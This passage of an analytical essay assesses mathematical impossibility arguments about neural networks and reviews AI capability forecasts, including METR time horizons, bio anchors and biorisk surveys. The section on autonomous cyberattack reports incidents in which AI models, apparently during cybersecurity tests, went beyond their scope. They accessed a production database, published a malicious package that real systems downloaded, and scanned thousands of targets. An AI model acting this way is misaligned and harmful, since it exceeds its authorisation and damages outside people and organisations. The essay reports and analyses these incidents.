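4. The polynomial has to be above the threshold when m is odd and below it when m is even, so it crosses the threshold n times as m goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree k can cross at most k times, so k must be n.

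At least one detector therefore has to look at the entire picture, which defeats the purpose of combining small pieces of evidence. Minsky and Papert also proved that detectors of any fixed size cannot decide whether a figure is in one piece once the picture is large enough.

Minsky and Papert had only an opinion about networks with more layers. They expected the extension to be "sterile", but called confirming or rejecting this an important research problem. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, interprets the broader claim to be that even multilayer networks could not represent complex functions at any practical size. A hidden layer of threshold gates can compute parity, so the missing piece was a way to train it. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams trained small multilayer networks on both XOR and parity by calculating gradients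 layer by layer, a method developers still use.

According to the sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved for a 1996 study, some leading groups had already moved away from neural networks by the late 1960s, and the book helped to justify a shift that was under way. In the simpler, popular story, the book ended funding for neural networks for more than a decade. On either account, people treated a theorem about one layer as if it applied to neural networks in general.

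### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues made a much broader claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), arguing that no method of machine learning, present or future, can feasibly produce human-like intelligence. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can use any learning method, has error-free examples of what people do in various situations, and knows that a suitable program exists.

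A situation s is a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains the ones that a person might show in situation s. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, such that

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The method has to find such a program with probability at least δ(n). Both ε and δ may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. This standard looks very low, since the method only has to find a program slightly better than chance, and only some of the time.

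Van Rooij and colleagues' proof works by contradiction and relies on a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara about a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives n-bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length predicts more than a fraction 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)) of them correctly, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. For n = 100 and c = 1/2, that limit is about 50.1%. Hirahara proved that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it under standard assumptions.

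1. Suppose some efficient method solves Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, and treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours.
3. Run the method several times, test each resulting program on new examples and keep the best one.
4. If that program clearly beats 50%, a perfect program exists. If not, no program of that length does better than chance.

This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, so the supposed method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem and conclude that anything built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which may look impressive but behaves unlike a person in exponentially many situations.

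The flaw is in step 2. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that a method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on Hirahara's strings. The contradiction arises only if the method has to work for every distribution of examples that an efficient process can generate. The theorem therefore shows that some distributions are infeasible to learn, which was already well known, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is one of them.

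Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of ImageNet photographs". The same proof would then rule out learning those labels, yet Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a network to predict them in 2012. It would also "prove" that no method can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Similarly, 3-SAT is NP-hard, but a particular list of conditions may be easy to satisfy.

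Repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour and a proof that this particular behaviour is hard to learn. The proof would also have to rule out every learning method with a helpful bias, such as the one convolutional networks have for images. One could try to base the proof on people's ability to carry out algorithms, including ciphers, but Guerzhoy replies that people do this with pen and paper. Learning may become easy if the training data include the written steps, and a failure to learn is of no interest if the data leave out a secret key. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like AI is learnable.

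According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers it significant that the proof covers only distributions that an efficient process can sample from. Guerzhoy answers that these still include cases where a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to be infeasible to reverse, generates the behaviour. Van Rooij and Guest published a further paper in June 2026. Radboud University's announcement of it, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, quotes van Rooij as repeating that no amount of training can reach human-level cognition, but contains no reply to the objection.

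The theorem's low standard also counts against its conclusion. Writing is human behaviour, and Finzi and colleagues' bound already guarantees that compressed language models predict unseen text about a thousand times better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that their theorem is about what happens as n grows without limit, which no test at a fixed length can settle. But a theorem about that limit doesn't support a prediction about the next few decades either.

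Guerzhoy's 2026 paper adds an argument from evolution. If physical processes on Earth produced people, and producing such a system is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. He suggests that anyone who accepts the premises should doubt P ≠ NP. A simpler explanation is that evolution had to solve only one problem of finite size, and NP-hardness doesn't imply that any single case is hard. Evolution took billions of years, but developers don't have to repeat its search because they train models on text written by the people it produced.

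Complexity theory has some practical bearing on the bounds on AI. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, says it has none, because its results mainly concern fully general solutions in the limit. Ciphers are an exception, since people choose key sizes so that breaking a typical key is infeasible in practice. Kearns and Valiant showed that learning to decrypt would mean breaking the cipher, so their result is informative about that task.

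### Does N² × d limit an agent?

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) base their argument on how much computation a transformer does. For an input of N tokens and vectors of length d, attention takes on the order of N² × d operations. The number of operations doesn't depend on how hard the question is. On their computer, Llama-3.2-3B always performed 109,243,372,873 operations for a 17-token prompt, whether the prompt was to explain renewable energy or solve an equation.

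They infer that a model can't correctly carry out any task that needs more operations than this. Their theorem is that if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, with n smaller than N, a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate". In the proof, they cite the time hierarchy theorem of Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns (1965), by which enough extra time always makes some additional problems solvable. As a corollary, they argue that models can't check the answers to such tasks either. *Wired* brought the argument to a wider audience in January 2026.

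The time hierarchy theorem is sound, but it shows only that such problems exist, and Sikka and Sikka's own examples don't all qualify. One is matrix multiplication. Two 100-by-100 matrices contain 20,000 numbers, so a prompt that lists them has a length N of at least 20,000 tokens. The schoolbook method takes 100³, or a million, multiplications, while N² is at least 400 million. The number of multiplications grows with the cube of the matrices' width, not the cube of N. Another example is counting the strings of length k that can be made from n tokens. Sikka and Sikka treat this as exponentially hard because listing the strings would take so long, but the answer is nᵏ, which can be calculated without listing them.

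The larger mistake is applying a limit on one token to a whole answer. One forward pass takes roughly N² × d operations, and a model runs another pass for every token it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, under their assumptions about precision and attention, a transformer that writes polynomially many tokens can solve every problem in P, which includes all the cubic-time tasks in the paper.

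Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, for two reasons. The first is that each step can still do only the same bounded amount of computation, but this matters only if a task can't be broken into steps of that size. The second is that developers allow far too few reasoning tokens for many complex tasks, which is a real constraint. For example, moving n disks in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. A model that has to write out every move may run out of tokens. But if it can run code, it can write a short program to print them all, and the computer's operations don't count towards N² × d.

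The theorem explicitly covers agents, but Sikka and Sikka concede that several language models working together can "obviously" do more than a single model can. They also mention combining models with more rigorous tools as a remedy. Given those exceptions, the limit applies only to an agent that gets few tokens and no tools, which isn't how developers build agents.

### Checking is often easier than solving

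A further problem with the corollary about verification is that its main example can be solved without exhaustive search. The example is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest one, which Sikka and Sikka say means comparing it with all the alternatives. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ of those. A textbook method instead works out the best way through each group of cities and reuses the results for larger groups. It takes about 20² × 2²⁰ steps, or 420 million, which a laptop can do in seconds. Sikka and Sikka exclude such shortcuts by assumption.

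They consider software an especially important case because writing and verifying it is one of the most common uses of language models. The number of states a program can be in grows exponentially with its number of components, so they argue that checking every state of a large program is infeasible. But a proof doesn't have to check the states one by one. To show that a loop never reads past the end of a list, for example, we can prove that the position is within the list at the start, and that if it is within the list before a step, it still is afterwards. Together, these cover every state the loop can reach, even if there are 2⁶⁴ of them.

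Finding a formal proof may take a lot of creativity, but a small conventional program can check it line by line, so the language model doesn't have to judge its own work reliably. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* describes Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof, in which a neural network suggests proof steps and a search explores many sequences of them. Because proofs can be checked this way, a longer search or more independent attempts make the system more likely to find one. The amount of computation in one forward pass therefore doesn't determine how hard a theorem the system can prove.

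In October 2026 Anthropic described a much larger application to software in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first found and fixed bugs that made the property false. Such work used to take experts years. For example, the proof for the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years.

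Each proof covers only the property it states. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't show that the library does what its users want, or that it is safe with larger inputs or several threads. There will also always be programs that nobody can verify. Still, Sikka and Sikka singled out software verification as a problem for language models, and 15 months after their paper, a language model was verifying software on a scale that human experts had not reached.

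### Do errors multiply?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a different reason for pessimism in talks from 2023 onwards. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the errors are independent and the model can never recover from one, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

For e = 1% and n = 1,000, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, so only about one answer in 23,000 would be correct. Half of all answers would go wrong within the first 69 tokens. LeCun concluded that models that generate text token by token need a major redesign.

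The arithmetic is right, but the result depends almost entirely on the two assumptions. The table holds constant the 1,000 tokens of correct work and the underlying error rate of 1% per token, and changes only how errors are distributed or what happens after an error.

| Assumption | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent and permanent | 0.004% |
| All the errors are in 1% of the answers, which are wrong throughout | 99% |
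| After an error, the model has a 10% chance of recovering at each token | 91% |
| The model works in ten stages of 100 tokens, and a perfect checker allows up to ten attempts at each | 90% |

In the second row, errors occur together because they all depend on whether the model interprets the question correctly. In the third, success means being on track at the last token. The probability of this settles at 10/(10 + 1) because the model's recovery rate is ten times its error rate. In the last row, a single attempt at a stage succeeds 37% of the time, but allowing up to ten attempts raises this to 99%. This takes about 2,700 tokens on average instead of 1,000.

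Real models make correlated errors and don't always notice their mistakes, so these numbers are only illustrations. They do show that one can't calculate a failure rate for long answers from an error rate per token without knowing how well the system corrects itself. The assumption of a perfect checker is realistic for formal proofs and fairly realistic for code with good tests. It is much less realistic for a business plan or a laboratory procedure, where an error may go unnoticed until much later.

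*Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro* describes a test of an agent built on GPT-5.5 Pro. The agent was given a hard problem, a conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It brainstormed, wrote a proof and then reviewed it, using an average of 106,700 reasoning tokens. In all eight trials it produced a correct or essentially correct disproof.

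With e = 1%, the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 10⁴⁶⁶ that even one trial would succeed. For eight successes out of eight to be as likely as not, e would have to be below one in a million. Far more plausibly, the model often took wrong turns and recovered. The perfect score shows that long chains of tokens need not fail in the way the formula predicts. However, OpenAI had already announced a disproof, so the researchers knew AI could solve the problem when they chose it, and the score doesn't show how often such an agent succeeds on open problems in general.

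### An impossibility argument that accepts universality

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have argued since 2022 that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. Their *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends this against the objection that neural networks can approximate any function. They argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems, that mathematics can model such systems only partially, and that a computer can't reproduce behaviour for which nobody can obtain an adequate model. They don't claim that the mind is non-physical or that computers are too slow.

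The formal part of the argument uses ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history is the same as the average over many parallel histories. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% per round, so after 100 rounds it is about 131 times the original amount. But a typical player wins 50 rounds and loses 50, and ends up with (1.5 × 0.6)⁵⁰, or 0.5% of the original amount.

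Machine learning minimizes error on past examples, and its guarantees depend on future cases coming from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so that the distribution keeps changing and low training error does not guarantee good performance later.

Their answer to the universal approximation theorem has three parts.

1. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training on finite data will find them.
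2. It covers fixed functions on bounded regions, while the range of situations in the real world is open and keeps shifting.
3. It assumes that there is a stable function to approximate, which is what they dispute.

They accept that the theorem shows representational capacity is "not the bottleneck". They give a similar answer to the argument that a computer could simulate a brain because brains obey physical laws. Even if that is true in principle, the simulation would need the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure.

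The first two parts of their answer are correct, and the first is enough to defeat the claim that universality makes general intelligence inevitable. The case for impossibility is weaker. A program may still succeed after the distribution changes, even though it is no longer guaranteed to. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet a program could learn its rule from a few hundred rounds and correctly advise people not to play. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a simple example doesn't generalize to real complex systems, but they don't prove where the boundary between the two lies.

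They also say that the human brain responds well to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. If so, at least one physical system has it. To show that no machine can have it, they would have to show that building such a system requires a full mathematical model of a brain. Developers have trained machines to translate and play chess without a full mathematical model of either skill.

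Landgrebe and Smith make one checkable prediction, that tests with new, unpublished material will show that machines can't cope with token sequences absent from their training data. The unit distance trials count against this, because GPT-5.5 Pro came out nearly a month before the first announced disproof and the agent had no web access. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics is what they call a logic system, one that explicit equations can describe, and that their thesis concerns open-ended human situations. That would save the thesis, but the thesis would then offer little reassurance about software, where many of the systems an attacker targets follow exact rules.

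Landgrebe and Smith's criticism of benchmarks is more persuasive. They cite an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed on a popular programming test, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith say this weakens the evidence for general intelligence but doesn't show that general intelligence is impossible.

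### What kind of limit is it?

Guerzhoy's 2026 taxonomy sorts arguments against language models by the kind of obstacle proposed. The task might be impossible for any computer, possible but intractable, beyond what the network can represent, or infeasible to learn from the available data. The fifth kind of argument is that human language isn't a computational process, so the comparison is a category error.

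Many of the arguments are about learning, including some that seem to be about something else. LeCun has also argued that language models lack a model of the world, and Judea Pearl has argued that they can't reason about the effects of interventions. Neither argument shows that a network couldn't represent these things, so Guerzhoy classifies both as claims about learnability. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is also about learnability, since they accept that representation isn't the obstacle. The formula for compounding errors fits none of the groups, because it concerns how reliably a trained model works.

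Guerzhoy calls this pattern surprising, but it comes partly from his method. When someone says that models lack a certain mechanism, he reads this by default as a claim about learning, because universal approximation theorems suggest that networks can represent almost any mechanism. This is a reasonable use of the theorems, and it leaves sceptics with the burden of explaining why training would fail.

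Emily Bender and colleagues' comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots" is an exception. Guerzhoy reads it as a claim about representation, because it likens language models to n-gram models, which predict the next word from a fixed number of preceding words. An n-gram model can't add two numbers of arbitrary length. In 2020 Bender and Alexander Koller made a more specific prediction. They noted that GPT-2 completed "Three plus five equals" incorrectly and argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. Later that year, GPT-3 could do such sums.

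The table shows how several of these arguments have fared. It also includes Roger Penrose's argument that computers cannot match human thought because of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable.

| Argument | Kind of limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Minsky and Papert on one layer | representation | proved, and still true |
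| Minsky and Papert on more layers | tractability | trained networks contradicted it |
| Language models as n-gram models | representation | true of n-gram models, which transformers are not |
| Bender and Koller on arithmetic | learnability | GPT-3 contradicted it |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | learnability | holds for arbitrary distributions, unproved for human behaviour |
| Penrose on Gödel's theorems | computability | Gödel's theorems hold, but nobody has shown that people escape them |

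The limits that held apply to precisely defined objects, such as a perceptron with small detectors or a learner that must handle every distribution. The forecasts went wrong, or remain unproved, where people extended a result to trained networks or human behaviour without a proof that covered them. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a wider survey, found the same weakness, with some theorems too specific to be useful and others reliant on unstated assumptions. It also covers limits on what people can guarantee about AI, such as the lack of any general method that can verify every program. Such a theorem gives no reassurance about dangerous capabilities, because it limits the people trying to control a system as much as the system itself.

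## How much should a universality proof move a forecast?

A short calculation shows how many percentage points a proof is worth. Let b be the probability that the architecture forbids the capability, meaning that no setting of its weights produces it. Let p be the probability that the capability arrives by some date if the architecture does not forbid it. A forbidden capability can't arrive at all, so the forecast is

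(1 − b) × p

A universality proof that covers the real system reduces b to 0 and raises the forecast to p, while a limit proof that covers it raises b to 1 and lowers the forecast to 0. The table shows both effects for p = 0.3.

| b | Before any proof | After a universality proof | After a limit proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 30% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 30% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 29.7% | 30% | 0% |

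With b = 0.1, the universality proof raises the forecast by 3 points and the limit proof lowers it by 27, because this forecaster already thought the architecture probably permits the capability. If a proof is certain to settle the question, there is a 90% chance that the forecast will rise to 30% and a 10% chance that it will fall to zero, which averages to the original 27%. Someone whose b was already zero should not change their forecast.

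Most published proofs cover an idealized transformer, so they should raise the forecast by less than the full 3 points. Suppose theorists would be certain to find such a proof if the real architecture permits the capability, and would have a 50% chance of finding one if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the proof then lowers b from 10% to about 5% and raises the forecast to 28.4%.

Ordinary evidence can easily move a forecast more than a universality proof can. For example, a forecast of 27% rises to about 53% after an observation that is three times as likely if the capability will arrive by the date as if it won't. A universality proof can't do this because it doesn't change p, except perhaps by persuading developers to try an architecture, as Sutskever's argument about ten layers did.

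Informed skeptics have often had a low p rather than a high b. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, written after GPT-3 came out, argues that scaling up such models was unlikely to make them existentially dangerous, partly because training may not find a rule the network can represent. It cites an experiment by Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon on Conway's Game of Life, in which a fixed rule turns one grid of cells into the next. A small convolutional network can reproduce the game exactly, so b is zero. Yet after training on more than a million random boards, the smallest network capable of this couldn't predict even two steps ahead. Networks with many more weights than necessary did better.

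The post also expresses doubt that a GPT model could discover general rules, such as Galileo's finding that a pendulum's period depends on its length but not its mass. GPT-3 had scored 35% on conceptual physics questions where guessing gives 25%. That doubt now looks wrong, since AI agents have disproved the unit distance conjecture. But it concerned what a model would learn in training, and the post already mentions Turing completeness, so another universality proof would not have corrected it.

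### Autonomous cyberattack

A forecaster might estimate the probability that an AI system will break into a real organization's computers with no person directing the intrusion. Pérez and colleagues proved in 2019 that transformers are Turing complete, and the theorem was no more informative in 2026 than it was then. Even in 2019, b should have been close to zero, because people often break into computers using ordinary programs, which an agent can also run. Almost all the change in a sensible forecast between 2019 and 2026 must therefore come from p.

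Some of the best-known evidence about p comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the human time. A model's time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50%. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

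An attack differs from a software task, but it also requires a long series of technical steps, each depending on the results of earlier ones. A forecaster who saw horizons grow from one hour to 27 hours had good reason to raise p substantially.

More direct evidence came in July 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had autonomously compromised outside systems. According to Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, Anthropic began checking transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests two days later and disclosed three incidents on July 30. One Claude model had accessed a production database, another had published a malicious Python package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third had scanned about 9,000 targets.

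Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case on September 9. In all four, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. The tests also ran without the safeguards built into Anthropic's released models. The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed it. A later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

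The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case on August 4. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. This rate reflects both ability and behavior, because the model may have been equally able to take such actions in the other 34 runs.

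The forecast as worded above is settled, since models have gained unauthorized access to real systems without anyone directing them to. A stricter question, such as whether an AI system could cause severe damage to a well-defended target, remains open, because the disclosures don't include success rates against such targets. The January incident also went unnoticed until August, so forecasters may learn about a capability months after it appears.

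### How much do time horizons tell us?

Time horizons are far more informative about p than a universality proof, but the longest tasks, which matter most for current models, are the least well measured. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and used estimates for the rest. In March, METR (2026) noted that it had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the resulting uncertainty was often a factor of two in either direction.

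A reanalysis published in November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), suggests that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. After accounting for people's failed attempts and uncertainty in human completion times, it found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

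Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. METR fits its curve on the assumption that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes but increased steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of a smooth-looking trend in time horizons can come from AI systems crossing a range where longer tasks are barely harder.

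METR's tasks may also not represent real work well. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies' tasks differ in kind from METR's, so the gap doesn't prove that METR's measurements are wrong, but it is evidence against reading "27 hours" as 27 hours of any office job.

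METR's newer tests, some of which rely on judgment rather than an automatic check, show a similar gap. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

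For cyberattacks, the 50% threshold can understate or overstate the danger. An attacker who can retry freely doesn't need to succeed half the time. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. A model could therefore be dangerous on tasks well beyond its time horizon. But if a single mistake alerts the defenders, even an 80% success rate may not be enough.

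Kinniment and colleagues note in the full title of their report that measurement is getting harder as models improve. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. A model's horizon also becomes almost impossible to estimate precisely when the model solves nearly every available task. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, gives the example of Opus 4.6, whose horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

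Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to extrapolate from such data. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. The Opus 4.6 estimate came out within weeks. In March she concluded that her forecast had been much too low and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. The 27 hours reported in November is much closer to her original median. The new tasks are harder, so the same models might have longer horizons on the old ones, but the published number does not support her revision.

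### Biological anchors

Cotra had earlier written one of the most influential forecasts in the field, a 2020 draft report on when AI would transform the world. The report estimates how large a model would need to be separately from how much data and computation it would take to train. A universality proof provides neither estimate. The Astral Codex Ten post *Biological Anchors* explains the report's main calculation.

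1. Take the human brain as a guide to the size of a sufficient model. This gives about 10¹⁶ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) per second. At roughly 10 operations per weight, the model has 10¹⁵ weights, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-3.
2. Use past machine-learning projects to estimate how much training a model of that size needs. The answer is about H × 10³⁰ operations.
3. Work out when a developer could afford this, given the growth of computing power and the rate at which better algorithms reduce the requirement.

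H is the number of seconds it typically takes for a learner to get feedback on its performance, and is unrelated to METR's horizons. If feedback takes a second, training requires 10³⁰ operations, ten million times as many as GPT-3. If it takes a day, training requires almost 10³⁵. Cotra considered six anchors of this kind, with different assumptions about the model and its training, and combined them into a single probability distribution.

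The first step still assumes that a network about as powerful as the brain could represent the necessary abilities. Universality proofs support that assumption in principle, but the number 10¹⁵ comes from biology. The second step is about sample complexity and computation, and can change the answer by many orders of magnitude even for a model of fixed size.

In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged that the report's premises were impressively accurate but its conclusion was about twenty years too late. The forecast event had not happened, so this verdict compares the report with newer expectations rather than with an outcome. The retrospective attributes most of the error to one parameter in the third step, the rate of algorithmic progress.

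An example with invented numbers shows how much the forecast depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose training currently needs 10³⁰ operations, the largest run so far used 10²³, and the computation developers can afford grows tenfold every three years. Developers would close the gap in 14 years if better algorithms cut the requirement tenfold every six years, and in 8.4 years if they cut it tenfold every two.

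A commenter on Astral Codex Ten offered the less flattering explanation that social pressure may have largely determined the final date. If so, a better estimate of algorithmic progress would only have led to adjustments elsewhere. This is hard to test, but it is possible in a model with many uncertain parameters. On either explanation, the error had nothing to do with whether suitable weights exist.

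### Expert forecasts about biology

Asking experts directly avoids such models, but the results have been uneven. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change that probability.

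The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists before 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

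Safeguards mattered about as much as capabilities in these forecasts. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. With protections against misuse of the models and mandatory screening of DNA orders, that estimate fell to 0.4%.

In a later study, forecasters made the opposite mistake. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use language models, including models without biosecurity safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the results with the predictions of 77 forecasters in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

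| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual rates are consistent with 5 successes among 76 people and 4 among 77. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit from the models, and it is weak evidence about models released since mid-2025. It is evidence against the large benefit that most forecasters expected at the time. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although virologists know the laboratory work best.

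The two results are compatible. The experts underestimated how soon a model would do well on a written test, and the forecasters overestimated how much that would help a beginner in a laboratory. The help a beginner gets matters more for danger, so a forecast based on test scores needs a separate estimate of how much those scores matter in practice.

Conditional forecasts may also be poor guides to what people will believe once the condition is met. The experts in the first survey said that the risk would rise fivefold if AI matched the virologists. Parry and colleagues surveyed people after o3 had done so, and the respondents' median forecast was still 0.3%. The two surveys used different groups and slightly different questions, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. After seeing the trial's results, Parry and colleagues' respondents lowered their median to 0.2%.

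### The November update of the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind "AI 2027", a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Its recent forecasts concern AI research, which could bring many dangerous capabilities sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as AI that a company would rather have than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% probability that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

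Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising. It attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

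Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated other measures, such as how much AI speeds up employees' work and how many research tasks it automates. These extrapolations mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But some of them rely on AI developers' self-reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

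In its more elaborate method, the group kept only the simulated futures from the August model that matched METR's estimate. Half of those reached the superhuman researcher by February 2027. But such a surprising result may mean that the model's structure is wrong, and the few futures that match may be wrong in the same way. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

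The group has erred in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, a figure later revised to about 75%. The August model then underestimated the pace of progress, if METR is right. Still, the group publishes numbers and dates and grades itself on them, and a forecast for 2027 will soon be easy to check.

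### Trends without a theory

Many of these forecasts depend on a trend continuing, but no theory predicts the length of the tasks an AI system will be able to do next year. Scaling laws predict a model's average loss, not its time horizon. A small change in the assumed doubling time also changes the forecast a lot. For example, extrapolating from 27 hours at METR's latest rate gives a very different result from using the rate it originally measured for 2019 to 2025.

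| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | about 270 hours | about 2,700 hours |
| 7 months | about 90 hours | about 290 hours |

After two years, the slower trend reaches about seven weeks of full-time work and the faster one well over a year.

The trend has already changed once, and the earlier data showed no sign that it would. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in these fields are easy to check automatically, so they suit reinforcement learning. If this explains the acceleration, the faster pace may not extend to abilities that are hard to score, and it could slow when developers run out of easy ways to expand this training.

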